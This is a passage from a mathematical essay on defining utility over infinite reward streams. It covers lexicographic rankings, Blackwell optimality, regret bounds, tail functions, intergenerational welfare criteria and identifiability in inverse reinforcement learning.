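Their discounted sums are γ/(1−γ), 1 and 0, so L is better than M and M is better than N. The continuity condition of von Neumann and Morgenstern then requires that, for some p, a mixture giving L with probability p and N otherwise is as good as M. The mixture's expected discounted sum is pγ/(1−γ). If p is above zero, this sum exceeds 1 once γ is greater than 1/(1+p), so the mixture is better than M. If p is zero, the mixture is N, which is worse than M. No p makes the mixture and M equally good, so continuity fails.

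This choice is equivalent to the one between 1 now and e later, because a chance p of receiving 1 at every later step has the same expected value as a certain p at every later step. Continuity holds for any single discount factor. The agent is indifferent when p = (1−γ)/γ, which is the utility of M if N has utility 0 and L has utility 1. This utility is 0.11 for γ = 0.9, 0.0101 for γ = 0.99 and 0.001001 for γ = 0.999. In the limit it would have to be 0, the same as the utility of N, even though M is better than N at every discount factor below one.

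No utility function can rank these lotteries by expected utility. Such a function would have to satisfy u(L) > u(M) > u(N), and then the mixture with p = (u(M) − u(N))/(u(L) − u(N)) would have the same expected utility as M, which contradicts what we just proved.

No utility function represents this ranking, even without the requirement about expected values. For each p between 0 and 1, compare the mixture above with an improved version that also pays 1 at step 1. The improved version is better, but any mixture with a higher p is better than both. If a single real number measured how good each lottery is, the two numbers for each p would bound an interval, and no two of these intervals would overlap. Each interval would then contain a different rational number, which is impossible because there are uncountably many values of p but only countably many rational numbers. *Optimising Utility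 Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Rodriguez-Soto, 2026) cites Gérard Debreu's proof that no utility function represents this type of ranking, called a lexicographic order.

A list of numbers does represent it, made up of the gain, then the bias, then the later terms of the expansion. For a lottery, each entry is the probability-weighted average over its outcomes. To compare two lotteries, one compares their gains, then their biases if the gains are equal, and so on down the list, as in alphabetical order. L has the list (1, −1), M has (0, 1) and N has (0, 0). The other three conditions on preferences still hold for lotteries over outcomes of finite processes, because any two lists can be compared, the comparison is transitive, and mixing both lotteries with a third multiplies every difference between their lists by the same positive number. Arbitrary infinite streams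 of rewards need not have a gain, and ordering them is a separate problem.

*Comparing Discounted and Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes* (Solms, 2021) describes an algorithm that works through the list in the same order. It improves the gain until it can't be improved further, then improves the bias among the policies with the best gain.

A list leaves more freedom than a single utility function. Adding 1,000 times the gain to the bias never changes the ranking, because the biases only matter when the gains are equal. The ranking therefore doesn't determine how much bias a unit of gain is worth. But for a given γ, an extra unit of gain is worth about 1/(1−γ) units of bias, and this rate goes to infinity as the expected lifetime does.

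Within one finite process, the difficulty has little practical effect, because any discount factor above the Blackwell discount factor gives an ordinary utility function with the same optimal policies as the list. Rodriguez-Soto calls a utility function quasi-representative if it has the same best policies as a preference relation, even if it does not reproduce the whole ranking. But no single discount factor gives such a function for every process, since the threshold 1/(1+e) can be as close to one as we like.

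One may doubt that anyone should want the limiting ranking, since it favours a one-in-a-trillion chance of 1 more per step over a certain million now. At an ordinary discount factor, this trade is worthwhile only if the agent's expected lifetime exceeds 10¹⁸ steps. A defender can reply that a million is a vanishing share of the total in an interaction without end. This reply is somewhat persuasive for environments with no natural or known discount factor, which is where Grand-Clément and Petrik recommend Blackwell optimality. But if the interaction ends with probability 1 − γ at each step, then γ determines whether the trade is worthwhile, and the limit is only an approximation, which is poor when the difference in gain is small compared with 1 − γ.

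### Regret as the discount factor rises

Some results about learning agents also use this limit. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, considers an agent that does not know which of finitely many Markov decision processes it is in and can hand any decision to an advisor. She defines regret as the best possible normalised value at the first step minus the agent's own, so it lies between 0 and 1. She proves that some policy keeps this regret below a constant times (1−γ)^(1/4) in every process. The constant depends on the number of processes and actions, among other things, but not on γ.

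The bound goes to zero slowly, and halving it requires an expected lifetime 16 times as long. Without the normalisation, the loss can be as large as a constant times (1−γ)^(−3/4), which grows without limit as γ approaches one. If the constant were 1, an agent with an expected lifetime of 10,000 steps could lose 1,000 units, and one with a lifetime of 100 million steps could lose a million. The guarantee therefore covers the gain but allows an unlimited loss of bias.

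Kosoy distinguishes two sets of actions that correspond to gain and bias. An action is in the first set if taking it once and then acting optimally loses no normalised value in the limit. The second, smaller set contains the Blackwell-optimal actions. In the example of the blue and grey buttons, pressing grey once lowers normalised value by (1−γ)/2, which goes to zero, so both buttons are in the first set but only blue is in the second.

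An agent that takes only actions from the first set can still do badly. If it chooses between blue and grey at random, it loses 1/4 per step, and its regret is 1/4 for every γ. Each press is optimal in the limit, but the number of presses that matter grows as fast as the loss from each one shrinks. Kosoy uses a bandit in the same way to show that always deferring to the advisor is not enough. The theorem assumes that the advisor takes only actions from the first set and takes some Blackwell-optimal action with at least a fixed probability, so the agent still has to learn which of these actions are Blackwell-optimal. The loss from a recoverable mistake enters the bound through a quantity closely related to the bias span, which is the difference between the highest and lowest biases of the states.

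The theorem has two limitations that bear on utility. First, it applies only if γ is above the Blackwell threshold of every process the agent considers possible, and these thresholds can be extremely close to one. Second, the policy depends on γ, because the agent uses its discount factor to set the length of its learning periods. Kosoy therefore says the algorithm is not "anytime". An asymptotically optimal agent is a single agent that gets arbitrarily close to optimal behaviour over time, whereas here each agent in the family may keep a positive regret, and only the sequence of agents approaches the optimum as γ approaches one.

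### Aversion to risk

So far, the agents in this limit care only about expected sums. Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2024), in *Blackwell optimality and policy stability for long-run risk sensitive stochastic control*, extended Blackwell's idea to agents that are sensitive to risk, and two later papers develop the result. Let C be the discounted total of an agent's costs. The agent minimises

(1/θ) ln E[exp(θC)]

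where E stands for the expectation and θ > 0 measures aversion to risk. When θ is close to zero, this is almost the expected cost. When θ is large, the worst possible cost dominates. The agent still has an ordinary utility function over whole histories, −exp(θC), but this function is no longer a discounted sum of rewards.

The best discounted policy may no longer be stationary, so Blackwell's theorem does not carry over as it stands. Discounting multiplies a cost at n steps from the start by γⁿ, which has the same effect on the choice as replacing θ with θγⁿ. The discounted costs shrink over time, and the agent is nearly indifferent to risk when they are small. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* therefore states the theorem separately for each step. For every n there is a threshold below one such that, for any γ above it, using the discounted policy's rule for step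 n at every step is optimal for the long-run risk-sensitive average. The paper assumes finitely many states and actions and a positive probability of moving from any state to any other in one step, though weaker conditions suffice. *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) shows that the limits of the values as γ goes to one solve the equation for the long-run average problem.

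In a slightly simplified version of an example from *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, the agent chooses between the same two actions every second step. The first costs nothing immediately, and at the next step costs 0 or 8 with equal probability. The second costs 1 immediately, and at the next step costs 8 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The expected total costs are 4 and 1.8, but the highest possible totals are 8 and 9. Without discounting, the formula implies that the agent prefers the second action when θ is below about 1.61 (the natural logarithm of 5) and the first when θ is above it.

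Take θ = 5. With γ = 0.99, the agent uses the first action until θγⁿ falls below 1.61, which takes about 113 steps, and then uses the second action forever. With γ = 0.999, it switches after about 1,133 steps. The switching time goes to infinity as γ approaches one, so at any given step the agent chooses the first action for γ close enough to one. If γ stays fixed and time grows, every agent in the family eventually chooses the second action. The limit in γ therefore preserves the agent's aversion to risk, while the limit in time makes the same agent look as if it cared only about expected cost.

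## Utility functions over an infinite future

Both limits so far start from a discounted sum of rewards and let time or patience grow without bound. One could instead start with a utility function that depends only on the limit, such as the agent's long-run average reward, or a function that is 1 if the agent presses red infinitely often and 0 otherwise. Apart from trivial ones, all such functions lack a property that every discounted sum has.

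### Continuity at infinity and tail functions

A utility function is continuous at infinity if events far enough in the future have arbitrarily little effect on it. More exactly, for every history and every tolerance ε there is a step n such that any history with the same first n steps has a utility within ε of the original. Discounted sums of rewards between 0 and 1 have this property, because the rewards after step n can change the sum by at most the total discount weight of those steps, which goes to zero as n grows.

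A tail function is a utility function whose value doesn't change when a finite number of steps are changed. The long-run average reward is a tail function if the reward at each step depends only on that step's action and observation. Changing the first million rewards then moves the average at step m by at most a million divided by m, which goes to zero as m grows. Some averages oscillate forever, so we use the limit inferior, which is the lowest level to which the average keeps returning. In the earlier example, where runs of 1s and 0s double in length, the limit inferior is 1/3.

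A utility function U with both properties must be constant. To prove this from the definitions alone, take any two infinite histories g and h, and for each n let hₙ be the history that follows g for the first n steps and h from then on.

1. The histories hₙ and h differ in at most n steps, so U(hₙ) = U(h), because U is a tail function.
2. The histories hₙ and g agree in the first n steps, so U(hₙ) converges to U(g) as n grows, because U is continuous at infinity.
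3. Every term of this sequence equals U(h), so it can only converge to U(h). Therefore U(g) = U(h).

Suppose that g gives a reward of 1 at every step, h gives 0 at every step, and hₙ follows g for the first n steps and h after that. With γ = 0.9, the normalised value of hₙ at step 1 is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.65 for n = 10 and 0.99997 for n = 100. As n grows, this approaches 1, the value of g. But the long-run average reward of hₙ is 0 for every n, while the average for g is 1.

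The proof requires U to be defined on the spliced histories as well as on g and h, but some environments make the spliced histories impossible. For example, if the first action fixes all later rewards at either 0 or 1, only two reward sequences are possible, and in both the long-run average equals the first reward. The same function can then match both a tail function and a continuous one on the possible sequences.

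Continuity at infinity is largely unrelated to von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition, which is about mixtures of lotteries. An agent that maximises its probability of pressing red infinitely often meets all four of their conditions, so its utility function is as well-defined by the ordinary standard as any discounted sum.

### When no policy is best

Suppose an agent can stop once, at a step of its choice. It gets no reward until it stops, and if it stops at step n, it gets a reward of 1 − 1/n at every step afterwards. Its utility is its long-run average reward, so stopping at step n has utility 1 − 1/n and never stopping has utility 0.

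No policy is best. Stopping at step 10 gives 0.9, stopping at step 100 gives 0.99, and stopping later always gives more. Randomising doesn't help, because if a policy has any chance of stopping, postponing every stop by one step raises its expected utility, and if it has none, stopping at step 2 is better. An agent that always compares stopping now with stopping at the next step waits forever and gets 0. The earlier agent that could collect t/(t+1) at step t had a best step for every discount factor and had none only in the limit, but here a single fixed utility function has no best policy.

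If utility is continuous at infinity and there are finitely many actions and observations at each step, a best policy exists. Take a sequence of deterministic policies whose expected utilities approach the supremum over all policies. There are only finitely many possible first actions, so infinitely many policies in the sequence share one. Infinitely many of those also agree on what to do at step 2 after every possible history, and so on. The shared actions form a policy that agrees, up to any given step, with policies arbitrarily far along the sequence. By continuity, its expected utility is the limit of theirs, so it is a best policy.

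The restriction to finitely many actions matters. If the agent could name any whole number n at step 1 and receive 1 − 1/n, its utility would be continuous, but it would have no best policy. A best policy can exist without continuity. For example, the function that is 1 if the agent presses red infinitely often is discontinuous, but always pressing red is a best policy for it.

An optimal policy can also fail to exist for reasons unrelated to the infinite future. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) proves that a complete and transitive ranking of probability distributions over outcomes need not have an optimal policy, and that adding a consistency condition guarantees a deterministic one. For example, suppose an agent makes a single choice, pressing red with probability p. It prefers higher values of p, except that it ranks p = 1 last.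 Its ranking is complete and transitive, but no p is optimal, because for every p below 1 there is a higher one that it prefers.

### Demski and Kosoy on discontinuous utility

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Abram Demski argues that discontinuous utility functions may be legitimate. In his example, an agent can press a button on any day it likes. Its utility is 10 if it ever presses the button and −10 if it never does. Waiting one more day doesn't change its utility, but waiting forever lowers it by 20.

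Demski points out that no program can compute this utility function. On a history with no press, a program would have to keep reading forever. A program that computes a utility to within some ε must halt after reading a finite part of the history, so the unread part can make only a small difference. Every computable utility function is therefore continuous at infinity.

Demski makes sense of the preference for a computable agent by dropping the requirement that the agent evaluate whole histories. In a framework due to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, the agent assigns probabilities and expected utilities directly to events, and these only have to be coherent with each other. Suppose the agent initially gives probability 1/2 to never pressing and probabilities 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, … to pressing first on day 1, 2, 3 and so on. Its expected utility is then 0, and falls to about −3.3 after one day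 without a press and to −9.4 after five. The agent can compute these values and can also compute that pressing now is worth 10, so it presses immediately.

In a review of the post, Kosoy doubts that this is needed or that it works. She thinks it is too early to generalise, because even the theory of agents with computable utility functions is far from complete. In a comment, she adds that discontinuous functions seem poorly motivated and remove the guarantee of an optimal policy. Her technical objection is that the expected utilities can be uncomputable too. Suppose a mechanism picks a random computer program before day 1 and presses the button on day n if the program halts after n steps. One can compute the probability of a press on any given day by simulating this process. But the probability that the button is ever pressed is the probability that a random program halts, which no program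 can compute.

Demski answers that he wants to cover every coherent set of preferences, to avoid ruling out some that people have. He would accept a bound on the agent's losses in place of an optimal policy, though he concedes that such a bound is harder to get for utility than for beliefs alone. He also concedes that when delay brings some benefit, an agent of the kind he favours could procrastinate forever while always believing that it would stop.

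Kosoy's objections seem right about acting on such a utility function, but they do not make the preference itself meaningless. The lack of a best policy is a limited problem when utilities are bounded, since some policy always comes within any chosen ε of the supremum. In the stopping example, an agent willing to lose 0.001 can stop at step 1,000. However, the utility function does not determine ε, and a smaller ε is always better.

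Tail functions have another drawback. As long as every continuation remains open, no finite history rules out any utility that was possible at the start, so an observer who knew the function could never tell from the record alone how well the agent had done. Demski's button does not have this problem, because one press permanently fixes the utility at 10.

### Rankings that treat all steps alike

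Economists face the same problem when they compare plans that affect all future generations. Each generation's welfare takes the place of a reward, and a plan produces an infinite stream of welfare levels. Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that giving later generations less weight was "ethically indefensible". The alternatives usually start from two conditions:

- Anonymity: swapping the levels of any two generations makes no difference.
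- Strong Pareto: raising the level of at least one generation without lowering any other makes the stream better.

Discounted sums violate anonymity because they weight early rewards more than late ones. The long-run average violates Strong Pareto because a gain to any single generation leaves it unchanged.

In *The limit of discounted utilitarianism*, Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018) compare several criteria that satisfy both conditions. Let u and v be two streams. Under the overtaking criterion, u is at least as good as v if, from some step on, the running total of u is never below that of v. Under catching-up, u's total may also stay below v's, provided the shortfall goes to zero. Under their own criterion, limit-discounted utilitarianism, u is at least as good as v if any shortfall in u's discounted sum goes to zero as γ approaches one.

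The criteria come apart on streams whose totals keep crossing. Compare 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, … with 1, 2, 0, 2, 0, …. The difference is 1, −2, 2, −2, 2, …, and its partial sums are 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on. Each stream is ahead infinitely often, always by 1, so neither overtaking nor catching-up can rank them. With weight 1 on the first step, the discounted sum of the difference is

1 − 2γ + 2γ² − 2γ³ + … = (1 − γ)/(1 + γ)

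This is 0.053 for γ = 0.9 and 0.005 for γ = 0.99, and it goes to zero as γ approaches one, so the two streams are equally good under the limit-discounted criterion. Blackwell optimality uses a stricter comparison, which ranks the first stream higher because the sum is positive at every discount factor below one.

The second stream is the first one postponed by a step, with a reward of 1 inserted at the front. This is a case of Jonsson and Voorneveld's compensation principle, under which postponing a stream makes no difference if its long-run average is inserted as compensation. If A is the discounted sum of a stream, the postponed stream with compensation c has the sum c + γA. The original sum exceeds this by (1 − γ)A − c, which is the stream's normalised value minus c. If the average exists, the normalised value converges to it as γ approaches one, so the right compensation is the average.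 Jonsson and Voorneveld prove that this principle determines the ranking of every pair of streams whose difference has a finite sum or eventually repeats, when taken together with Strong Pareto and the condition that only differences between streams matter.

The following pairs, mostly adapted from their paper, show where the criteria disagree:

| First stream | Second stream | Overtaking | Catching-up | Limit-discounted |
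|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 0, 1, 0, 1, … | First is better | First is better | First is better |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | The same, postponed with 0 | First is better | Equal | Equal |
| 1 at steps 2, 4, 8, …, otherwise 0 | The same, postponed with 0 | First is better | First is better | Equal |
| 2, 0, 2, 0, … | The same, postponed with 1 | No ranking | No ranking | Equal |
| 0 at steps k! to 2k! − 1 for every k, otherwise 1 | The same, postponed with 0.9 | No ranking | No ranking | No ranking |

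If overtaking or catching-up ranks one stream at least as high as another, so does the limit-discounted criterion, but it may turn a strict preference into a tie. It also ranks more pairs, though not all, as the last row shows. The runs of 0s in that row cover steps 1 to 3, 6 to 11, 24 to 47 and so on. As γ rises, the stream's normalised value drops to about 3/4 each time γ to the power k! passes 1/2 and returns to nearly 1 in between, so its difference from 0.9 changes sign infinitely often.

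A real-valued utility function compares every pair of streams. These three criteria each leave some pairs unranked, so no such function can represent any of them.

### Complete rankings that nobody can write down

Jonsson and Voorneveld recount that Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete, transitive rankings, with no missing comparisons, can satisfy anonymity and Strong Pareto. But Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no real-valued function represents any of these rankings.

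This follows from the two conditions, by an argument like the one for lexicographic rankings. Assign every rational number between 0 and 1 to a different step. For each real number p between 0 and 1, let stream A(p) give 1 at the steps whose rational number is below p, and 0 elsewhere. Let B(p) be the same stream with one extra 1. B(p) is better than A(p) by Strong Pareto. If q is larger than p, A(q) has infinitely many 1s that A(p) lacks. Moving the extra 1 of B(p) to one of those steps makes no difference, by anonymity, and A(q) then gives at least as much at every step and more at some, so A(q) is better than B(p). A utility function would therefore have to assign each p its own interval, from the utility of A(p) to that of B(p), and none of these intervals could overlap. As before, there are too many values of p for this to be possible.

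Svensson's proof also does not show how to construct the ranking. It relies on the axiom of choice, which allows infinitely many selections at once without a rule for making them. *Social welfare relations and irregular sets* (2020) summarises two results that imply this is unavoidable. William Zame showed that any complete ranking with anonymity and Strong Pareto yields a set of numbers with no well-defined length. Luc Lauwers showed that a complete ranking with anonymity yields a non-Ramsey set even if only improvements at infinitely many steps have to count.

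A non-Ramsey set divides the infinite sets of whole numbers into two classes so that every infinite set has infinite subsets in both classes. Simple rules fail to do this. Sorting sets by whether their smallest member is even, for example, puts every infinite subset of the even numbers in the same class. Proving that a non-Ramsey set exists requires the axiom of choice, so if a ranking's existence implies that a non-Ramsey set exists, economists take the ranking to have no explicit description.

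Later work weakens the Pareto condition to find when explicit rankings are possible. In *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders*, Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2020) require an improvement to count only if it affects a share of steps that does not vanish in the long run. With anonymity, this still rules out both a real-valued representation and an explicit description. *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2020) weakens the condition further, requiring an improvement to count only if the share of steps it affects approaches one. An explicit ranking then exists if and only if the number of possible welfare levels is finite.

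With finitely many levels, the limit inferior of the average gives a complete ranking that treats all steps alike and counts any improvement to almost all steps. Every improvement then has at least some minimum size d, so improving almost all steps raises the long-run average by at least d. With infinitely many levels, improvements can shrink towards zero, as the red button's extra 1/t does. Red is better than blue at every step, but both have the same long-run average. Nobody can specify a complete ranking that treats all steps alike and always counts such shrinking improvements.

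Under conditions that favour less inequality between generations, *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders* (2026) gives explicit rankings for some sets of welfare levels and shows that for others a ranking would imply that a non-Ramsey set exists. The result depends on how the levels are ordered.

### Preferences from a distance

Another way to define a preference by a limit is to move the options further and further away. *Removed Preferences* (Noor, 2011) is motivated by the idea that people judge better when the consequences are not immediate, as when someone asks a smoker how he would feel about his children smoking. In Noor's definition, an agent has a removed preference for x over y if, beyond some distance, it always finds x at least as good as y.

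Suppose an agent weights a reward k steps away by 1/(1+k). It prefers an immediate reward of 1 to a reward of 1.1 at the next step, which it values at 0.55. If the first reward is τ steps away and the second comes one step later, their values are 1/(1+τ) and 1.1/(2+τ), so the agent prefers the larger reward once τ exceeds 9. For any positive e, it prefers a reward of 1 + e to a reward of 1 that comes one step earlier, if both are far enough away. But if both rewards are 1, the agent prefers the earlier one at every distance.

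The removed preference over such two-step streams therefore compares total rewards first and uses timing only to break ties. Like other lexicographic rankings, it has no real-valued utility function, although Noor does not discuss this. He defines a continuous version, the closed removed preference, which also ranks x at least as good as y if the removed preference ranks some options arbitrarily close to x and y that way. Under this version, the earlier and the later reward of 1 are equally good, and the undiscounted total represents the preference.

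Noor proves a general result for streams of a fixed, finite length. If the weights are positive and never increase, and the ratio of each weight to the previous one never falls, then the closed removed preference has a utility function. This function is a geometrically discounted sum whose discount factor is the limit of that ratio. For the weights 1/(1+k) the factor is one, and undiscounted totals of infinite streams can be infinite, so Noor restricts the length. His result also applies to an ageing agent with the weights 1/(k(k+1)) attached to fixed steps. The ratio k/(k+2) rises to one, so at a late enough step the agent ranks plans for the next ten steps almost exactly by their undiscounted totals.

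A removed preference need not exist for every pair, because an agent might prefer x at every even distance and y at every odd one. Noor shows that the ranking is complete and transitive if moving two options further away can reverse the agent's preference at most once. Discounting can produce more than one reversal. With the weights 1/(1+k), however, the difference in value between two finite reward streams is a ratio of polynomials in τ, which changes sign only finitely often, so the removed preference is still complete.

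### Separating the near future from the distant future

An agent may also care about both the limit and the near future. Drugeon and Ha-Huy (2018), in *Towards a Decomposition for the Future*, derive two rankings from one preference over streams. In the distant-future ranking, stream x is at least as good as stream y if, after any common beginning that is long enough, continuing with x is at least as good as continuing with y, up to an arbitrarily small amount. The close-future ranking compares long beginnings of x and y followed by the same continuation.

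Given certain conditions on the original preference, each ranking has a real-valued utility function unless it is trivial. The distant-future one is a tail function, and what happens late enough makes as little difference as one likes to the close-future one. With one further condition, the original utility is a weighted average of the two. An example is

U = (1 − χ) × (normalised discounted sum) + χ × (limit inferior of the rewards)

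where χ lies between 0 and 1. For χ = 0.2, a stream with 1 at every step up to 1,000 and 0 afterwards has a utility of almost 0.8, and the reverse stream has a utility of just over 0.2. When χ is strictly between 0 and 1, U is neither continuous at infinity nor a tail function, so the constancy proof does not apply to it.

Without the further condition, the weight on the distant future can depend on whether that future is better or worse than the near one. Suppose the weight is 0.2 when the distant future is better and 0.5 when it is worse. A stream worth 0.4 in the near future and 0.8 in the distant future then has utility 0.48. If the two values are swapped, the utility is 0.6.

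Drugeon and Ha-Huy show that an agent's concern for the distant future can't always be measured by how much it values a constant gain or loss that starts very late. In a simple version of their example, the utility is min(x₁, max(x₂, L)), where x₁ and x₂ are the first two rewards and L is the limit inferior of the whole stream. If all rewards are 0 until some late step, both x₁ and x₂ are 0, so the utility is 0 whether the later rewards are 1 or −1, and the agent appears to ignore the distant future. But a stream that starts with 0.8 and 0.2 and then gives 0 forever has utility 0.2, which rises to 0.5 if the rewards are 0.5 from some step on, however late.

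### Fully patient preferences

Khan and Stinchcombe (2014), in *Patient Preferences, Intergenerational Equity and the Precautionary Principle*, call a preference patient if changing a finite number of rewards never affects it. Any utility function that represents a patient preference is therefore a tail function of the rewards. They give several explicit examples, including the limit inferior of the rewards, of their running average, and of the normalised value as the discount factor γ approaches one.

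Patience alone does not guarantee that a utility function exists. An agent could rank reward streams by the limit inferior of their rewards and break ties by the limit superior, the highest level to which the rewards keep returning. This ranking is complete and patient, but it is lexicographic, so no real-valued function represents it.

The explicit functions can value a random choice between reward streams differently from the stream of its expected rewards. The limit inferior of the average reward is 1/3 for the stream with runs of doubling length, and also for the same stream with the 1s and 0s exchanged. If a fair coin decides between the two, the agent's expected utility is therefore 1/3. Yet the expected reward at every step is 1/2, and a stream that gives 1/2 for certain has utility 1/2. The agent would therefore give up some reward to replace the coin toss with its expected reward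 at each step. Khan and Stinchcombe point out the similarity to models of caution under ambiguity, in which an agent evaluates each option by the worst of several probability distributions.

Functions called Banach–Mazur limits avoid this. They assign a number to every bounded stream, and the number for a sum of two streams is the sum of their numbers, so the two streams above would get numbers that add to 1. Delaying a stream by a fixed number of steps does not change its number. The usual proof that these functions exist uses the Hahn–Banach theorem to extend the ordinary long-run average to streams that have none, but it gives no formula for the extension.

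Khan and Stinchcombe apply patient preferences to a fishery in which the remaining fish reproduce at each step. If the planner also treats all generations alike, then from any nonzero initial stock, an optimal plan yields the utility of the largest catch that the stock can sustain forever. If the stock starts small, the planner can stop fishing until it recovers. The lost catch has no effect on utility, even if the planner waits a further million years before fishing again.

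## What behaviour in the limit reveals about a utility function

Unlike a designer, who knows the utility function and asks which parts of it affect behaviour, an observer has only the behaviour and must infer the utility function from it. Machine-learning researchers call this problem inverse reinforcement learning. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one can recover a controller's cost function from its optimal policy.

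### One environment

Many reward functions fit an agent's behaviour even if the observer knows the environment, the discount factor and the agent's whole policy, and knows that this policy is optimal from the first step. The simplest is a constant reward, under which all policies are equally good. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that watching the agent in more environments never rules this out. No method can be sure to recognise an agent that is indifferent to everything, because such an agent may act exactly like one that wants something. The observer therefore has to assume that the reward is not constant. Even then, the policy does not determine the scale of the rewards or any added constant.

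Potential shaping is a less obvious change with the same property. It assigns a potential Φ to each state and adds γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state) to the reward for each step. For example, a room might be either warm (Φ = 1) or cold (Φ = 0), with γ = 0.9. The change then adds 0.9 when the room warms up, subtracts 1 when it cools down, and subtracts 0.1 for each step on which it stays warm. An agent that starts in the cold, warms the room at once and keeps it warm gains 0.9 at first, then loses a discounted total of 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.9, so its discounted sum of rewards is unchanged. In general, the potential of each new state cancels at the next step, so the discounted sum changes only by −Φ(first state), whatever the agent does.

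Potential shaping therefore changes the reward function, but if the agent always starts in the same state, it only adds the same constant to the utility of every infinite history. Utility functions that differ only by a constant are ordinarily treated as the same. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a converse, that an agent's preferences between lotteries over whole histories determine its reward function except for its scale, potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and the rewards for steps that cannot occur.

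An optimal policy determines much less about the utility function than these preferences do. Skalse and colleagues show that the policy remains optimal if one chooses any value for each state, sets the rewards of the optimal actions to match, and gives every other action any reward that leaves it worth less. An agent that keeps the room warm may value warmth at 1 and cold at either 0.99 or 0. If the observer sees only the states that the agent visits, the rewards in other states are even less constrained, as long as they don't give the agent a reason to go there.

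Rewards can also depend on the outcome of an action. Suppose pressing a button shows heads or tails with equal probability. A reward of 1 for heads and 0 for tails has the same expected value as a reward of 1/2 for either, so the two can't be distinguished from behaviour in this environment. If the coin landed heads 90% of the time, the expected rewards would be 0.9 and 0.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that this ambiguity can leave the expected rewards completely undetermined wherever a new environment has different transition probabilities.

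An observer can learn more from an agent that makes mistakes than from one that always acts optimally. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the value of taking the action and then acting optimally, and β measures how reliably the agent picks the best action. If β = 1 and the agent presses red three times as often as blue, its Q for red is ln 3 (about 1.1) higher than its Q for blue. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the observer knows β, such a policy determines the reward function except for potential shaping and the redistribution of reward between outcomes.

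Cao and colleagues reach a similar result for agents that receive a bonus for acting randomly, and explain it by counting. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 40 rewards, but the policy has only 30 independent probabilities, because the four in each state add up to one. That leaves ten numbers undetermined, one for each state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the underlying result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who published it in 2002. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to more general state spaces, where the rewards are also undetermined wherever the agent has zero probability of going.

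Cao and colleagues also show that the observer can often recover the reward up to a constant by watching agents with the same reward but different discount factors. In the room example, the shaping for γ = 0.9 does not cancel for an agent with γ = 0.5, which acts as if every step ending in warmth gave it an extra reward of 0.4. Watching agents with the same reward in sufficiently different environments can also reveal the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for such observations to be enough.

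An observer can infer less about the utility function of an asymptotically optimal agent than about that of an optimal one. The asymptotically optimal agent may do anything for its first million steps, and anything after histories that it never produces. With the original blue and red buttons, every policy is asymptotically optimal, so the agent's presses don't rule out any utility function. A Boltzmann agent with a fixed β doesn't converge to optimal behaviour, because it keeps choosing worse options at a constant rate. To converge, it would have to stop making these mistakes, but the observer needs them to measure its preferences.

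### Agents that change their minds

Discounting has so far been geometric. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* addresses the same question for agents that discount delayed rewards differently, and whose plans may therefore be inconsistent over time. In its example, an agent can buy a gym membership for a reward of −1, then exercise for −16, and then enjoy a benefit of 30. It can go home instead of buying or instead of exercising. A reward k steps away has weight 1/(1+k).

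At the start, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it beats going home. Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. The paper describes three ways to act on such preferences:

- A resolute agent sticks to the plan that looked best at the start. It buys the membership and exercises.
- A naïve agent follows whichever plan looks best at each step, without expecting to change its mind. It buys the membership and then goes home.
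- A sophisticated agent foresees its later choices and takes the best action given those choices. It goes home without buying.

An observer who assumes the wrong model can misjudge the rewards. Going home immediately fits a sophisticated agent with these rewards, but it also fits a naïve agent for which the benefit is only 20. For that agent, the full plan is worth −1 − 8 + 6.7, or about −2.3.

The paper then gives each model a Boltzmann version, so that the probabilities of actions reflect the size of rewards. For naïve and sophisticated agents, two reward functions produce the same policy exactly when, in each state, the values they give to every action differ by the same amount. This amount can vary between states, because the probabilities depend only on differences between the values of actions available in the same state. For any choice of amounts, a matching reward function can be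 constructed by working backwards from the end of the interaction. The paper gives no exact result of this kind for resolute agents, whose action in a state may depend on when they reach it.

This remaining freedom matters for predicting what an agent with the same rewards but different discounting would do. Suppose an agent can stop or continue, and continuing leads to a choice between two final options. Now suppose the reward for both final options rises by 10 and the reward for continuing falls by 5. For an agent that gives the next step a weight of 1/2, these changes cancel, so it makes the same choices as before under all three models. But for an agent with geometric discounting and γ = 0.9, continuing is now worth 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4 more. The paper proves that such a pair of reward functions exists for every starting reward, in nearly every environment it considers, if the two agents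 give the next step different relative weights.

These theorems cover environments that end within a fixed number of steps, so they do not apply directly to the limit. The resolute agent corresponds to an agent whose weights are attached to fixed steps, since both keep the utility function they had at step 1. For the other two kinds of agent, an observer who knew all the rewards would still find a different utility function at each step.

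### The same policy in many environments

A policy covers every history, so it also determines what the agent would do in every other environment. Suppose the observer knows how the agent behaves in the limit in all of them, and the reward depends only on the latest observation. Some restriction like this on the reward is necessary, because otherwise a reward function could reward the agent just for following its own policy.

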